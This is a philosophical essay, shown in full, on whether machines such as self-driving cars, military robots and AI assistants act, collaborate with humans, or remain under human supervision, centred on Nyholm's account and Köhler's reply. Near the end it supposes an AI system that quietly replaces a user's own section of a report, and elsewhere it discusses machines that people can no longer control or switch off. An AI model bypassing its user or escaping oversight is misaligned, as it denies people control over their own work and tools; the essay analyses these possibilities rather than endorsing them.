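# Collaborative and performative agency: whether humans remain the ones who act when machines are involved

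## What it means to act, and to act together

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely having effects. Most people think adult humans have this capacity and hammers don't. Machines that drive, write letters or place orders are harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about whether such machines act, people act through them, or people and machines act together.

A passenger in a self-driving car is reading a book on the way to buy groceries when a cyclist swerves into the lane and the car brakes. Who braked? The passenger entered the address and pressed the start button but never saw the cyclist. The engineers who wrote the driving software did not know about this cyclist. The car's computer detected the cyclist and applied the brakes, so perhaps the car braked, or perhaps the company that operates it did, in whatever sense companies do things. Or perhaps nobody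 did, and the car slowed down much as a door swings shut on a spring. Choosing among these answers requires a view about what acting is.

### Acting

Alvarez and Hyman point out in *Agents and their actions* that everyday talk of agency covers anything that makes things happen, including beavers that build dams, oxygen that rusts iron, and the cleaning agents sold in shops. Philosophers of action usually use a narrower sense, and most of them start from G. E. M. Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes their shared view that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description, and that to act intentionally is, at least typically, to act for a reason.

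The phrase "under some description" matters because one action can have many true descriptions, and the agent may know it under some of them and not others. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), tied intentional action to the question "Why?", in the sense that calls for the agent's reasons. Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down, and by doing so works a pump, refills a house's water supply, and poisons the people who live there. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, retells another of her cases, in which a man sawing a plank may not know that the plank is Smith's, yet sawing Smith's plank is not a further action. In Davidson's example, a person turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar was not part of the plan, but the person still did it, because the same event was intentional under the description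 "turning on the light".

Davidson added a theory of what makes the event intentional. A desire and a belief that fit together (wanting light, thinking that the switch will provide it) cause the movement and also make sense of it from the agent's point of view. They must cause it in the right way. Suppose the passenger wants the car to stop, panics at the thought, and hits the emergency button with a flailing hand. The desire caused the stop, but the passenger did not stop the car on purpose. Some philosophers accept the point about descriptions but not the point about causes. From here on, "the standard account of action" means the view, common to both camps, that an action is behaviour that is intentional under some description and that the agent's reasons or mental states explain.

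On this account the passenger probably did not brake. If asked "Why did you brake?", the passenger would truthfully answer "I didn't." The passenger intentionally went shopping by car. Alvin Goldman's more generous version counts whatever an intentional action generates as something the agent also did. If pressing the start button generated everything that happened on the trip, then the passenger stopped for the cyclist unintentionally, like alerting the burglar. But on so loose a reading, stopping was also an act of the engineers, and of the cyclist, whose intentional swerve set off the brakes.

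On the standard account, whether the car acted when it braked depends on whether it has anything that can properly be called beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. Others ascribe beliefs to an animal whenever that best explains its behaviour. Daniel Dennett requires only that treating a thing as having beliefs and desires lets us predict what it will do. So the standard account does not by itself rule machines out, but whether it includes them depends on a long-unresolved question in the philosophy of mind.

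A functionalist about agency starts with what a system can do. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a simple robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. It keeps searching until it finds one, then moves it, say into a bucket. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) treats this as the most basic kind of agency, because the robot pursues a goal based on representations of its surroundings, even if it can do nothing else. He ranks more demanding kinds of agency above this one, up to the kind that includes the ability to understand criticism and reply to it. Nyholm doesn't object in principle to Anscombe and Davidson, but he thinks that with robots it is better to find out first which functions they can perform.

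Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states the functionalist idea more precisely. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it would like them to be, and it can act on its environment to pursue its goals in light of its representations. For example, List believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes there. A car seems to fit the same pattern when its sensors register a cyclist, its software aims to reach the shop without hitting anyone, and its computer applies the brakes. On the functionalist account, then, the braking is the car's own action.

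The pattern is close to Davidson's, and the two accounts differ mainly in how much they require of a belief. An internal state that encodes "cyclist ahead" is enough for List's purposes, whereas Davidson would also require that the car be able to talk and reason with what it encodes. This richer notion fits badly wherever adult humans are not involved. Pacherie argues in *Agency* (2026) that taking human intentional action as the starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency, and a good deal of animal behaviour looks like action without looking like the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. But List's bar may be too low, since a thermostat also registers a temperature, has a setting, and acts to close the gap between them. One can hold that there are several kinds of agency and that the standard account describes only the intentional kind. The car might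 then act in the way Pettit's robot does but not in the way the passenger does. That seems the least strained reading, although it means that "Did the car act?" has no answer until the kind of agency is specified.

### Acting together

Neither account explains what makes an action *ours*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from John Searle. When it starts to rain, people scattered about a park each run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, a dance company performs a piece in the same park, with exactly the same movements. The dancers are doing something together, while the people running from the rain are not. Most theorists conclude that the difference lies in what the participants intend.

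Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention in terms of the ordinary intentions of individuals. He treats an intention as a kind of plan that settles a question, stays fairly stable, leads the planner to look for means, and rules out conflicting options. In a lecture, Bratman (2014) gave five conditions for two people, Ann and Ben, to share an intention to paint a house.

When Ann and Ben paint a house together, each intends that *they* paint it. Ann does more than intend to paint and expect Ben to paint too. If she intends the joint result, she has reason to help Ben when he runs out of brushes and to keep out of his way, so that her own plans stay consistent.

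Ann and Ben's intentions also interlock. Each intends that they paint the house by way of the other's intention that they do so. Bratman contrasts this with a man who intends that he and someone else go to San Francisco, and plans to do it by throwing them into the trunk of his car. The two would be going together only in what Bratman calls the "mafia sense".

Each participant intends that they respond to one another as they work and that their detailed plans come to fit together. If Ann means to paint the whole house green and Ben means to paint it purple, their plans conflict, but they may still share an intention as long as both want their plans to become compatible, which is their reason for bargaining over the colour.

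Each person keeps their intention only as long as the other does. This may be because neither would want to act alone, as with Romeo and Juliet, because neither could, as with two people moving a piano, or because they have given each other assurances.

Finally, all of this is what philosophers call common knowledge. Each knows about the other's intentions, knows that the other knows, and so on.

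Bratman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient for shared intention, but he does not say they are necessary. He limits them to small groups where nobody has authority over the others, such as duets and quartets but not orchestras with conductors. The partners need not have the same reasons. Ann may be painting because she hates the colour, and Ben because he hates the mildew.

David Velleman saw a problem with the condition that each person intends the joint result. To intend something is to settle it, and Ann cannot settle whether they paint if Ben also has a say. Bratman replies that a person can intend what lies partly outside her control as long as she can reasonably predict the rest, just as someone can intend to work on a tan this afternoon if the forecast is good. One can fairly ask whether Ann can regard Ben as she regards the weather and still be sharing something with him.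 Another objection is that the conditions are too demanding. *Joint action without and beyond planning*, a thesis from the University of Edinburgh, points to young children at play and animals that hunt in groups, who seem to cooperate without the planning or the grasp of other minds that Bratman's conditions require. These cases do not refute Bratman, since he claims only that his conditions are sufficient, but they do show that failing to meet them is weak evidence that two parties are not acting together.

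Margaret Gilbert thinks that personal intentions, however arranged, are not enough for people to act together. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) imagines Sue Jones out walking alone when Jack Smith starts walking beside her. They are not walking together, even if each secretly wants to continue beside the other. Gilbert says that something is still missing even if these wishes are common knowledge between them. Her test is what happens when Jack draws ahead. If they were out for a walk together, Sue would be entitled to call out that he is going too fast. If they have only matching wishes that both know about, she may want to call out and may predict that he would slow down if she did, but she has no standing to complain.

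A short exchange gives Jack and Sue that standing. Jack asks whether he may join her, and Sue says that she would like the company. Each has now openly expressed readiness to take on the goal jointly, which in Gilbert's view is enough to create a joint commitment. Unlike a pair of promises, it binds both of them at the same moment. From then on, each owes it to the other to keep the walk going, each may rebuke the other for a lapse, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert calls them a "plural subject" of the goal.

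Gilbert's later statement of her theory, *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), includes a case where her theory and Bratman's give different answers. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank. Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway, and José privately plans to complain about his knee, so neither personally aims to get there. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal, since they remain jointly committed to it. Bratman's conditions are not met, because neither of them intends that they reach the bank.

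Bratman and Gilbert also disagree about obligations. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he traces this to an ordinary moral principle that one should live up to expectations one has deliberately raised. If two raiders plunder a village and one slacks, he argues, the other has no right to hold him to his share, yet they are still raiding together. Gilbert answers that the slacker does owe his partner a share of the work, in a sense that is not moral. Her critics find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong, and some suspect that her account is circular, since openly expressing readiness to one another already looks like something two people do together. Her point about rebuke seems hard to deny in the case of ordinary walks. The ban on leaving is easier to doubt, and Gilbert herself softens it by allowing that partners may agree from the start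 that either can drop out at will.

### Tools, orders and companies

Joint action has neighbours that are easy to confuse with it, and the trip to the grocery shop resembles all of them.

A carpenter who drives in a nail does not act together with the hammer, because the hammer has no plans that could fit with the carpenter's and can neither owe nor be owed anything. For List, a robotic floor cleaner or a pre-programmed factory robot may also be best seen as an advanced tool. But something can be both a tool and an agent in the thin, functionalist sense. Pettit's robot is both when somebody switches it on to tidy a room, since the person is using it and it is pursuing a goal.

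Giving an order is different again. When an officer orders a soldier to open a gate, giving the order and opening the gate are two actions, and the order is the soldier's reason for the second. The soldier need not know or care what the open gate is for, so the two need not share an intention about anything beyond it. Bratman leaves out such cases when he sets aside authority. Gilbert's account covers some of them. If people openly express readiness to be bound by one member's decisions, that person's decisions then commit them all. A ship's crew may act together under a captain in this way, but an instruction shouted at a stranger creates no joint commitment.

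A further possibility is that a group such as a company is itself an agent. Pettit argues for this with a puzzle about voting. Three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport in Chicago, and they agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails on exactly one count, a different one for each colleague, and so concludes that they should not take it. But two of the three vote yes on each count, so if the group reasons from its votes on the separate counts, it will board a train that none of its members thinks it should board. Pettit infers that such a group can have a mind of its own. A sceptic can reply that the three members are the ones following the voting rule, and that their intention to follow it explains everything. List instead argues that economists and students of international relations cannot explain what firms and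 states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives a provisional reason to think they are agents.

Even if groups can be agents, belonging to one is not the same as acting jointly with its members. An American graduate student in the 1960s might have done rocket research with money the United States was spending to win the space race, while caring only about a career and a mortgage. The student would have been part of the country's effort without sharing the intention behind it. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes a university administrator who believes in her office's aims but watches the institution issue statements that seem to her beside the point. She would say "the university" did it and hesitate to say "we". People can also act together without forming a new agent, as List notes of workers on strike.

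Typing an address into the car looks like using a tool, and also a little like telling a driver where to go. If the operating company is an agent and controls the car, the passenger may be a customer for whom the company did the braking.

### What "humans remain the agents" can mean

When an engineer, a regulator or a philosopher says that humans remain the agents, the claim can mean any of three things.

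The claim that humans remain the ones who act can mean that only humans act, and artefacts never do. If this exclusive claim is true, a self-driving car can slow down but cannot brake in the sense in which a driver brakes. There may then be no act of braking at all, since the claim does not imply that the passenger or the engineers braked. Anyone who holds the exclusive claim must also explain how companies, which are not human either, can be said to act, and will probably have to say that talk of what a company intends is shorthand for what its managers intend.

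The phrase can also mean that machines may act, but only under humans who start, supervise and manage what they do (the dependence claim). Or it can mean that only humans can answer for an action, whoever or whatever performs it (the responsibility claim).

The exclusive claim is the strongest, because if artefacts never act, then no artefact acts without supervision and no machine has actions of its own to answer for. The weaker claims can be true even if the exclusive claim is false. Suppose the car acts in the way Pettit's robot does, but the passenger started the trip, company staff are monitoring it, and either the passenger or the staff could stop the car. The exclusive claim is then false, but the example is consistent with the dependence claim.

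In another version of the story, the owner has died and the company has folded, but through some oversight the car still makes its weekly trip to the shop, with nobody watching or able to call it back. It brakes a little late for the cyclist. If that is an action, the dependence claim is false as well. The responsibility claim, that machines cannot answer for what happens, may still be true, because the car cannot understand a complaint about its braking or defend itself against one. If anyone can answer for the late braking, it is a human being. The claim would still hold if no human fairly could, a case philosophers call a responsibility gap.

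The responsibility claim does not follow from the dependence claim. An adult trainee works under supervision and still answers for her own mistakes. List tentatively defends the view that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible agents. If the car had such a system, supervised by a human, the dependence claim could be true while the responsibility claim was false.

Finding a human to blame also does not show that the human was the one who acted. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for someone else's free, intentional action just by deliberately creating the conditions that bring it about. If he is right, a company could bear all the blame for a late stop even if the car, not the company, performed it.

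Each claim needs different evidence. The exclusive claim depends on what acting requires, so finding out who was monitoring the car could not confirm or refute it. The responsibility claim depends on what it takes to be responsible for something and whether a machine could meet that standard. The dependence claim is partly about who starts the machine, who is watching and who can step in, so its truth could vary from car to car.

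## Nyholm's account: machines as supervised collaborators

Sven Nyholm, professor of the ethics of AI at LMU Munich, has defended a version of the dependence claim, that machines may act but only under humans who start, supervise and manage what they do. He set it out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (online 2017, print 2018). The paper opens with two crashes from 2016, one involving a Google car and one a Tesla, but Nyholm bases his account on ordinary trips and missions, in which the machine does what people want. He concludes that the car or the military robot does act, in collaboration with the people in charge of it.

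### The view that machines act alone

Nyholm criticizes ethicists who write about automated cars and weapons as if the machines made their own decisions. Patrick Lin writes that truly autonomous vehicles will have to replicate human decision-making. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe driverless systems as making split-second decisions about life and death, and Robert Sparrow thinks that automated weapons can choose their own targets. Mark Coeckelbergh is the most explicit, writing that when someone uses an automated car, "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine".

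Deciding and choosing are central to the ordinary idea of agency, so these writers treat the machines as agents. Nyholm complains that they mostly assume this without much argument, but he ends up agreeing with much of it. He rejects the further idea that the machines act independently of people.

Sparrow's argument about "killer robots" shows why the further idea matters. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who cannot fully control or predict what the weapon will do, or the commanding officers, whose orders do not fully determine what it does. Punishing the weapon makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. If he is right, the weapon can kill someone and nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death.

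Nyholm replies that unpredictability and a lack of full control do not by themselves remove people's responsibility. Suppose someone chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they cannot predict or control it. We can sensibly hold them responsible for the harm it does. Nyholm infers that a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an autonomous agent in some non-trivial sense, so he thinks we need to know what kind of agency it has.

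The inference is a little hasty, because the equipment example works only if the user knows that the equipment is dangerous. A person who buys a car with an excellent safety record has no such knowledge, and might be blameless for a freak accident even if the car were not an agent. But Nyholm is right that Sparrow's argument is persuasive largely because of the idea that the weapon acts for its own reasons, and he can fairly question whether that idea is accurate.

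Nyholm prefers a picture from a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. According to the board, there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors, and "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". He also cites the philosopher David Gunkel's remark that the distributed agency of corporations is a good precedent for thinking about machines. Nyholm uses both sources only to introduce an alternative, and neither proves anything about cars. His own argument starts from a ranking of kinds of agency.

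### Four grades of agency

Nyholm labels all the grades "domain-specific" because a system may be able to do something only in one setting, such as traffic. The simplest grade is basic agency, which he defines as "pursuing goals on the basis of representations, within certain limited domains". Pettit's robot and a self-driving car both have it. The car's goal is to reach its destination, and its representations come from its sensors and its internal model of the surroundings.

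Principled agency is the pursuit of a goal, again on the basis of representations, under rules that allow only some ways of reaching it. Nyholm uses sport as an example. A footballer wants to get the ball into the net but may not carry it there, and following that rule takes more than getting the ball in by any means. The car also has principled agency, because its makers program it to follow the traffic rules strictly on the way to the shop.

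Nyholm describes supervised and deferential agency as principled agency exercised under an authority "who can stop us" or take over control. In sport, this might be the referee. For a car, depending on the design, it may be the person in the seat, who can take over some or all of the driving, or the engineers who monitor how the cars perform and update their software and hardware. In either case, Nyholm says, the car must always defer to somebody.

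Responsible agency also involves pursuing goals using representations and within rules, but a responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct and defend or change that conduct on the basis of principles. This takes more than deferring to an authority, as a player does when obeying a referee. It is more like two people arguing about whether a tackle was fair, where neither can order the other about and each owes the other a justification. The car cannot discuss its reasons for braking or take responsibility for braking late, so it does not have responsible agency.

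Nyholm does not think these are the only kinds. He notes that Kantians would want to add the ability to act on principles that one has chosen because they could serve as laws for everyone.

Supervised agency fits oddly in Nyholm's ranking because it depends on who else is there, while basic, principled and responsible agency depend on what the agent can do. If the passenger gets out and the engineers permanently stop supervising the car, it loses its supervised agency even though its computer hasn't changed. Nyholm recognizes this and calls such agency "social" because its definition includes a relation to other agents. But this means that a machine does not become more sophisticated by acquiring a supervisor, and that the dependence claim rests on a relationship that can end while the machine keeps operating.

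The supervision can also be quite limited. In the story of the cyclist, the passenger can stop the car but is reading a book. The engineers may study the car's performance closely, but their later updates cannot stop it during this trip. Nyholm's definition requires an authority that both watches and can intervene, but here one party watches and another can intervene, at different times. He accepts indirect control, however. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019) summarises his condition as requiring that humans be able to control the cars, "even if only indirectly", and to update them. On that reading, saying that people supervise a car often means that somebody can change how it will drive in future.

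### Toys and leaves

Nyholm uses a comparison with a small child to show that the car isn't acting alone while people merely look on. The child can cross the room to get its toys and follow its parents' rules, and it answers to its parents, but it cannot yet argue about the merits of what it is doing. The car is similar in these respects, although the child can do far more kinds of things.

In one example, a child plays with its toys because it wants to, while its parents watch and could stop the game. The child is supervised but acts on its own, which Nyholm calls individual agency.

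In the other case, a parent tells the child to rake the leaves, then watches to make sure the child does it the way the parent wants. Nyholm says this is better thought of as collaborative agency, which means doing something together with somebody else, even if the child is "doing most of the work". The child is serving a goal the parent set, and the parent monitors and corrects the raking.

A parent supervises the child in both examples, so supervision cannot distinguish individual from collaborative agency. According to Nyholm, the difference is who initiates the activity and whose goals or wishes it is based on. The child initiates the playing, while someone else initiates the raking.

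But the parent's role also changes between the examples, from guarding the child who plays with toys to managing the child who rakes leaves. Suppose the parent wants an hour's quiet and says, "Go and play." The game is now other-initiated, it serves the parent's wish, and the parent is still watching over it, but parent and child are hardly playing together. The raking seems to be collaborative because the parent directs how the child does it, towards a result that the parent wants. This does not weaken Nyholm's case much, since the people who design and maintain a car do direct how it drives, but it suggests that "manage" matters more than "initiate" in his formula.

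With the examples in place, Nyholm's argument about the car runs as follows.

1. A self-driving car has supervised and deferential agency.
2. The car does not set its own goals. The traveller decides to go to the grocery shop, and designers and lawmakers set the goals that concern safety and traffic rules.
3. Supervised agency in the service of a goal that another party has set, and under that party's authority, is collaborative agency.
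4. So the car's agency is collaborative, and the car does not act on its own.

The same argument applies to a military robot. Commanding officers set its goals, and if they are unhappy with its performance, they stop using it or ask the engineers to change it.

In the leaf-raking example, one parent both wanted the leaves raked and supervised the raking. With the car, these roles are divided. The lawmakers who set the speed limit don't supervise individual trips, and the passenger who chose the destination may not know how the car keeps its distance from cyclists. Nyholm considers an owner whose car the manufacturer still monitors and updates. He suggests that the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. The car then collaborates with its owner by carrying out the owner's travel plans, and with the company by helping it to serve a customer. He admits that this makes it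 hard to say which human is responsible for what, a difficulty de Jong takes up. The car may therefore take part in two collaborations whose human members have never met.

Nyholm closes with a comparison of the car, the small child and the adult, which comes to this:

| Within some domain, can it ... | Self-driving car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| pursue a goal in light of its surroundings? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
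| keep to rules while doing so? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| work under someone who can stop it or take over? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can also work without such a person |
| understand criticism and respond with reasons? | No | No | Yes |
| act on its own? | No | Yes | Yes |
| act together with others? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| be the responsible party in charge of a collaboration? | No | No | Yes |

The car and the child differ only in whether they can act on their own. The "No" for the car is stronger than the argument warrants. The premises are about how people now use cars, so they show that the car does not act alone on the way to the shop, but not that it is unable to. To show that, Nyholm would also need the premise that nothing in the car could give it a goal that no person had set. That is plausible for the cars of 2017, and he may have thought it obvious.

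The table also shows that Nyholm rejects the exclusive claim that only humans act. He answers "Yes" for the car on basic, principled and supervised agency, and he says that it makes sense to attribute "significant forms of agency" to such machines, so anyone who cites the paper to show that humans are the only agents has misread it. When the car brakes for the cyclist, the car itself does the braking, but it serves people who wanted to get to the shop safely and is under the authority of people who can change how it drives. The paper therefore supports the dependence claim, though with a qualification, since Nyholm writes that we should "almost always" see the agency of such robots as part of a collaboration with humans.

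### A sheepdog, a conscript and a thermostat

Most readers will accept that people supervise cars to some degree and that cars do not choose where to go. The third premise, that supervised work for someone else's goal is collaborative, is more doubtful. Nyholm supports it mainly with the example of the child and the leaves, so it is worth testing on other cases.

A shepherd who wants the flock in a pen sends a dog around behind it, whistling the dog left or right and ready to call it off. The dog did not choose the goal and works under someone who can stop it, so by the premise the two are collaborating. That seems right, since people do say that a shepherd and a dog work together, even though the dog does nearly all the running. If the dog goes off and rounds up the neighbour's ducks while the shepherd just watches, it is acting on its own, as Nyholm's distinction implies. But a sheepdog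 is keen to herd, and it pays attention to the shepherd as well as to the sheep. This may be why people so readily say that the two work together. The car is not keen to do anything, and it does not in any obvious sense pay attention to a partner. So the dog fits the premise but gives it little support in the case of machines.

Suppose a conscript is guarding a bridge in a war he thinks is wrong. The army chose the goal, a sergeant is watching, and the conscript will go to prison if he walks away. The premise implies that he is collaborating with the army, and that a prisoner who digs a ditch at gunpoint is collaborating with the guard. Few people would describe either case that way. The conscript has not openly expressed readiness to take on the goal jointly, as Gilbert requires, and he does not intend that he and the army hold the bridge, as Bratman's conditions require. Nyholm could answer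 that he uses "collaborative" for any work that one party does under another's direction, willingly or not, and he does say that he has hierarchical collaborations in mind. But he introduces the term as "doing things together" and cites Gilbert's work on walking together. A reader who accepts the premise because of those associations is assuming more than this broad sense of "collaborative" supports.

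The conscript example also shows that people who work under supervision are still responsible for what they do. If the conscript shoots a fisherman, he has to answer for it, even though he was working under a sergeant for someone else's goal. Nyholm holds the humans in a human–robot collaboration responsible for two reasons. They initiate, supervise and manage the collaboration, and unlike the robot, they are capable of morally responsible agency. The conscript example suggests that the second reason matters at least as much as the first.

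The thermostat is a harder case for Nyholm's account. A householder sets it to 20 degrees, gives it a rule against running the boiler at night, and can override it at any time. If a thermostat has goals and representations at all, it meets the definition of supervised and deferential agency. Since the householder set the goal, the premise then implies that the two of them are heating the house together, which is hard to take seriously. Nyholm might deny that a thermostat represents anything, but his definitions set no threshold for representation. Or he might accept the result and add that the thermostat's agency is very slight, in which case "collaboration" means little more than that somebody set the device to work and can switch it off.

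Part of the premise still holds. Whoever or whatever does supervised work for another party's goal is not the only party to it, and this is true of the dog, the conscript and even the thermostat. The further claim that the worker and the supervisor act *together* is true of the dog, strained for the conscript and seemingly empty for the thermostat. Köhler objects to this further claim in *Instrumental Robots*. He grants that current AI has supervised agency but denies that the humans and the machine act together. The dependence claim, that machines act under humans, can be true whether or not the machines are anybody's partners.

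### Where the account stops

Nyholm limits his account to machines that people can control, at least indirectly, and can stop or update. He allows that people might lose control of advanced robots or be unable to turn them off. Such robots would not be collaborating with anyone, and they could cause harm for which no human is responsible. His extreme case is a military robot that appears out of nowhere and joins a battle. He thinks that machines out of control need a separate framework, which he does not try to supply, and that fears about them should not shape what we say about machines we do control.

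That division is reasonable, but it depends heavily on deciding which side of the line a machine is on. The abandoned car that still makes its weekly trip to the shop fits neither category. The trip is other-initiated, since the car did not choose it, but Nyholm divides only supervised agency into individual and collaborative, and nobody is supervising the car. The car still has principled agency without any human in charge, because it pursues a goal and obeys the traffic rules.

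Nyholm also moves here from description to recommendation. He calls it "imperative" to design and use cars and weapons that people will be able to control and to update or at least stop, and he says that collaborative agency is perhaps the only kind it is desirable for such machines to have. The argument doesn't guarantee that a particular machine meets this recommendation, because the first premise is a factual claim about who can intervene, which someone has to check for each kind of machine.

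Robot companions are a different sort of exception. Nyholm says that if someone wanted to build a robotic friend or lover, it could make more sense to aim for a much more autonomous and independent form of agency. He does not elaborate, but we expect a friend to do more than carry out our instructions. The exception implies that a car's inability to act on its own has to do with what cars are for and how people build them. If companions of that kind are possible, being an artefact does not in itself prevent something from acting independently.

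### What Nyholm has said since

*Humans and Robots* (2020) keeps the main points of this account. According to Sand's review, Nyholm again uses the analogy with parents and sorts human–robot collaborations by factors such as who supervises the machine, switches it on, understands it and monitors it. Sand finds this a convincing case against treating robot agency as something a machine either has or lacks.

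In *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm also discusses how different robots are from human beings. He writes that "the inner life of a robot is robotic in nature" (quoted in Durt 2022) and that we should not confuse it with the inner life of a person or an animal. He argues that people are too ready to credit robots with human-like minds, not that robots cannot have minds. In a review of the book, Durt agrees that human and robot agency are very different but complains that it leaves both "robot" and "human" vague and does not discuss borderline cases such as certain chatbots. That omission matters more now than it did in 2020, because an account that starts from cars and weapons needs an explanation of how it extends to systems that mostly produce text.

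Nyholm's textbook *This is Technology Ethics* (2023) discusses whether a machine could be a *moral* agent, starting from List's claim that there is no conceptual reason why an AI system could not be one. The 2017 paper said only that the car cannot take responsibility as a human can, which leaves open the possibility that other systems could be moral agents.

When AI companies began to launch assistants that carry out tasks for their users, Nyholm turned to whether people could keep control of them. Milano and Nyholm (2024) argued in *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf* that it may not be possible to offer such products ethically and lawfully. Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) then addressed control directly in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* In 2017, Nyholm had thought it safe to assume that humans control cars and military robots, but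 he and his co-authors treat control over assistants as an open question. His account has not changed, since it always applied only where humans can control the machine, but he no longer takes it for granted that the newest machines meet this condition.

Nyholm has become more guarded about whether AI systems are agents at all. According to the introduction he wrote with Kasirzadeh and Zerilli to *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues in his own chapter that, on some philosophical understandings of agency, it is an open question whether various AI technologies are agents "of philosophically interesting kinds". He does not rule out that they are, but he wants to define AI in terms other than agency. Shea (2026), reviewing the volume, quotes him as wanting definitions that allow for "AI technologies that aren't agents". He takes the same position in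 a talk, *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, about the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who both define AI in terms of agency.

Floridi replies to Nyholm in the 2026 volume, arguing that AI is a new form of agency without intelligence. As Shea reports this view, an AI system has programmable goals and adapts based on data, but has no consciousness or intentionality. This is closer to what Nyholm wrote about cars in 2017 than to Nyholm's current position. In the earlier paper, Nyholm also attributed agency to machines based on what they can do, without considering whether they understand anything.

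Much of the difference between the paper and the talk comes from the question each addresses. A definition of AI has to cover programs that recommend films or sort X-rays, and one can deny that all such programs are agents and still hold that a self-driving car is one. The later notion of agency is also more demanding. Nyholm and colleagues explain it as the ability to act, make decisions, engage in practical reasoning "and so on", and nobody in 2017 was claiming that a car engages in practical reasoning. Still, the paper called the agency of cars and weapons "significant", while the talk leaves open whether AI technologies are agents "in any significant sense". This strongly suggests that Nyholm has grown less sure.

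Nyholm's later caution does not commit him to the exclusive claim, because he leaves open the possibility that the claim rules out, but it does make the idea of collaboration less secure. If an AI system turns out not to be an agent of any interesting kind, its user has nobody to collaborate with, and any action involved when it drives to the shop or drafts a letter belongs to the people who use, build or run it.

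## Whether a machine can be a partner in joint action

Sebastian Köhler argues in *Instrumental Robots* (2020) that a machine could be an agent without being anyone's partner. He accepts most of what Nyholm says about cars and weapons but rejects the word "collaborative".

### Köhler's objection

Köhler adopts a functionalist account of agency and thinks that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably qualifies as an agent. It represents the position on the board, aims to win, and picks its moves accordingly. He calls such systems "minimal agents", meaning agents that cannot be morally responsible, and puts small children and animals in the same class. He also accepts Nyholm's claim that current AI has supervised agency.

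1. By collaborative agency Nyholm means doing something together with somebody, in the sense that theorists of joint action discuss.
2. Doing something together in that sense requires a shared intention.
3. A machine can work under supervision, and do its job perfectly, without sharing an intention with anyone.
4. So supervised agency is not enough for collaborative agency.
5. Most AI systems in use now or soon will not share intentions with the people they serve.
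6. What those people are doing is using an agent as an instrument.

Köhler argues that supervised work need not involve a shared intention, using one of Nyholm's own examples, in which a traveller supervises a car in autopilot mode and would take over if necessary. Suppose the car intends to drive to a certain address, and the traveller intends to use the car to get home. Neither intends that they drive home together, yet the trip goes as it should. Köhler expects most AI systems to be like this car, because people build them to perform a service, which does not require a joint aim.

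Theories of shared intention differ on which capacity the machine lacks. For Gilbert, it would be the capacity to have obligations. John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes machines by definition. Köhler adds that if we dropped the biology, we would have no independent way to check whether a machine had such an intention. Köhler therefore thinks Bratman's theory is Nyholm's best option. That theory requires the machine to be able to intend that *we* do something, and Köhler doubts that most AI systems will have this ability.

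Köhler also considers the reply that Bratman wrote about equals, while Nyholm has bosses and subordinates in mind. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's theory to groups in which one member has authority. In Shapiro's version, the subordinate intends to adopt the other's orders as parts of its own plan and to revise the rest of the plan to fit. But this version still starts from a shared intention, so Köhler thinks it does not support counting the car as a partner in joint action.

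The argument succeeds against Nyholm's premise that supervised work for another's goal is always collaborative, provided Nyholm meant "together" in the demanding sense. The broader conclusion about most AI systems is less secure. A car can do its job without sharing an intention, but this does not show that no AI system ever shares one, and Köhler leaves open in a footnote that some might. He also treats Bratman's conditions as necessary for a shared intention, though Bratman does not. Finally, he says all accounts agree that joint action always requires a shared intention, but several philosophers deny that it does.

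### Writing a report with a machine

Cars are an easy case for Köhler because the passenger does so little. Suppose instead that Dora, who runs a town library, has to report to the council on whether the library should open on Sundays, and asks an AI system to write the report with her. They agree on an outline. Dora writes the section on staffing and the system drafts the one on costs. The system points out that her figures count the weekend caretaker twice. Halfway through, she concludes that the council will accept only a trial period, and the system rewrites its section to fit.

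Bratman's conditions begin with each party intending that they write the report. Dora herself may not meet this condition. Many people in her position intend to write a report *using* the system, much as they would use a search engine, and then there is no shared intention of Bratman's kind, whatever goes on inside the machine. If she does intend that they write it, the system might still have only the simpler goal that a good report should exist. Catching the error about the caretaker is consistent with either goal, since the error makes the report worse. The two goals could lead to different behaviour if the system could write the staffing section better than Dora can. A partner who intends that they write the report would have some reason to leave the section to her and offer advice, whereas a system that aims only at a good report would have no such reason unless she told it to keep out.

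The same case bears on whether the intentions interlock. A system that quietly replaced Dora's section would reach the goal without her, like the man in Bratman's example who travels "with" somebody he has thrown into the trunk of his car. AI systems can work with her or bypass her, depending a good deal on their instructions. This makes it harder to credit them with an intention of their own that Dora take part, although a human research assistant's conduct also depends on instructions.

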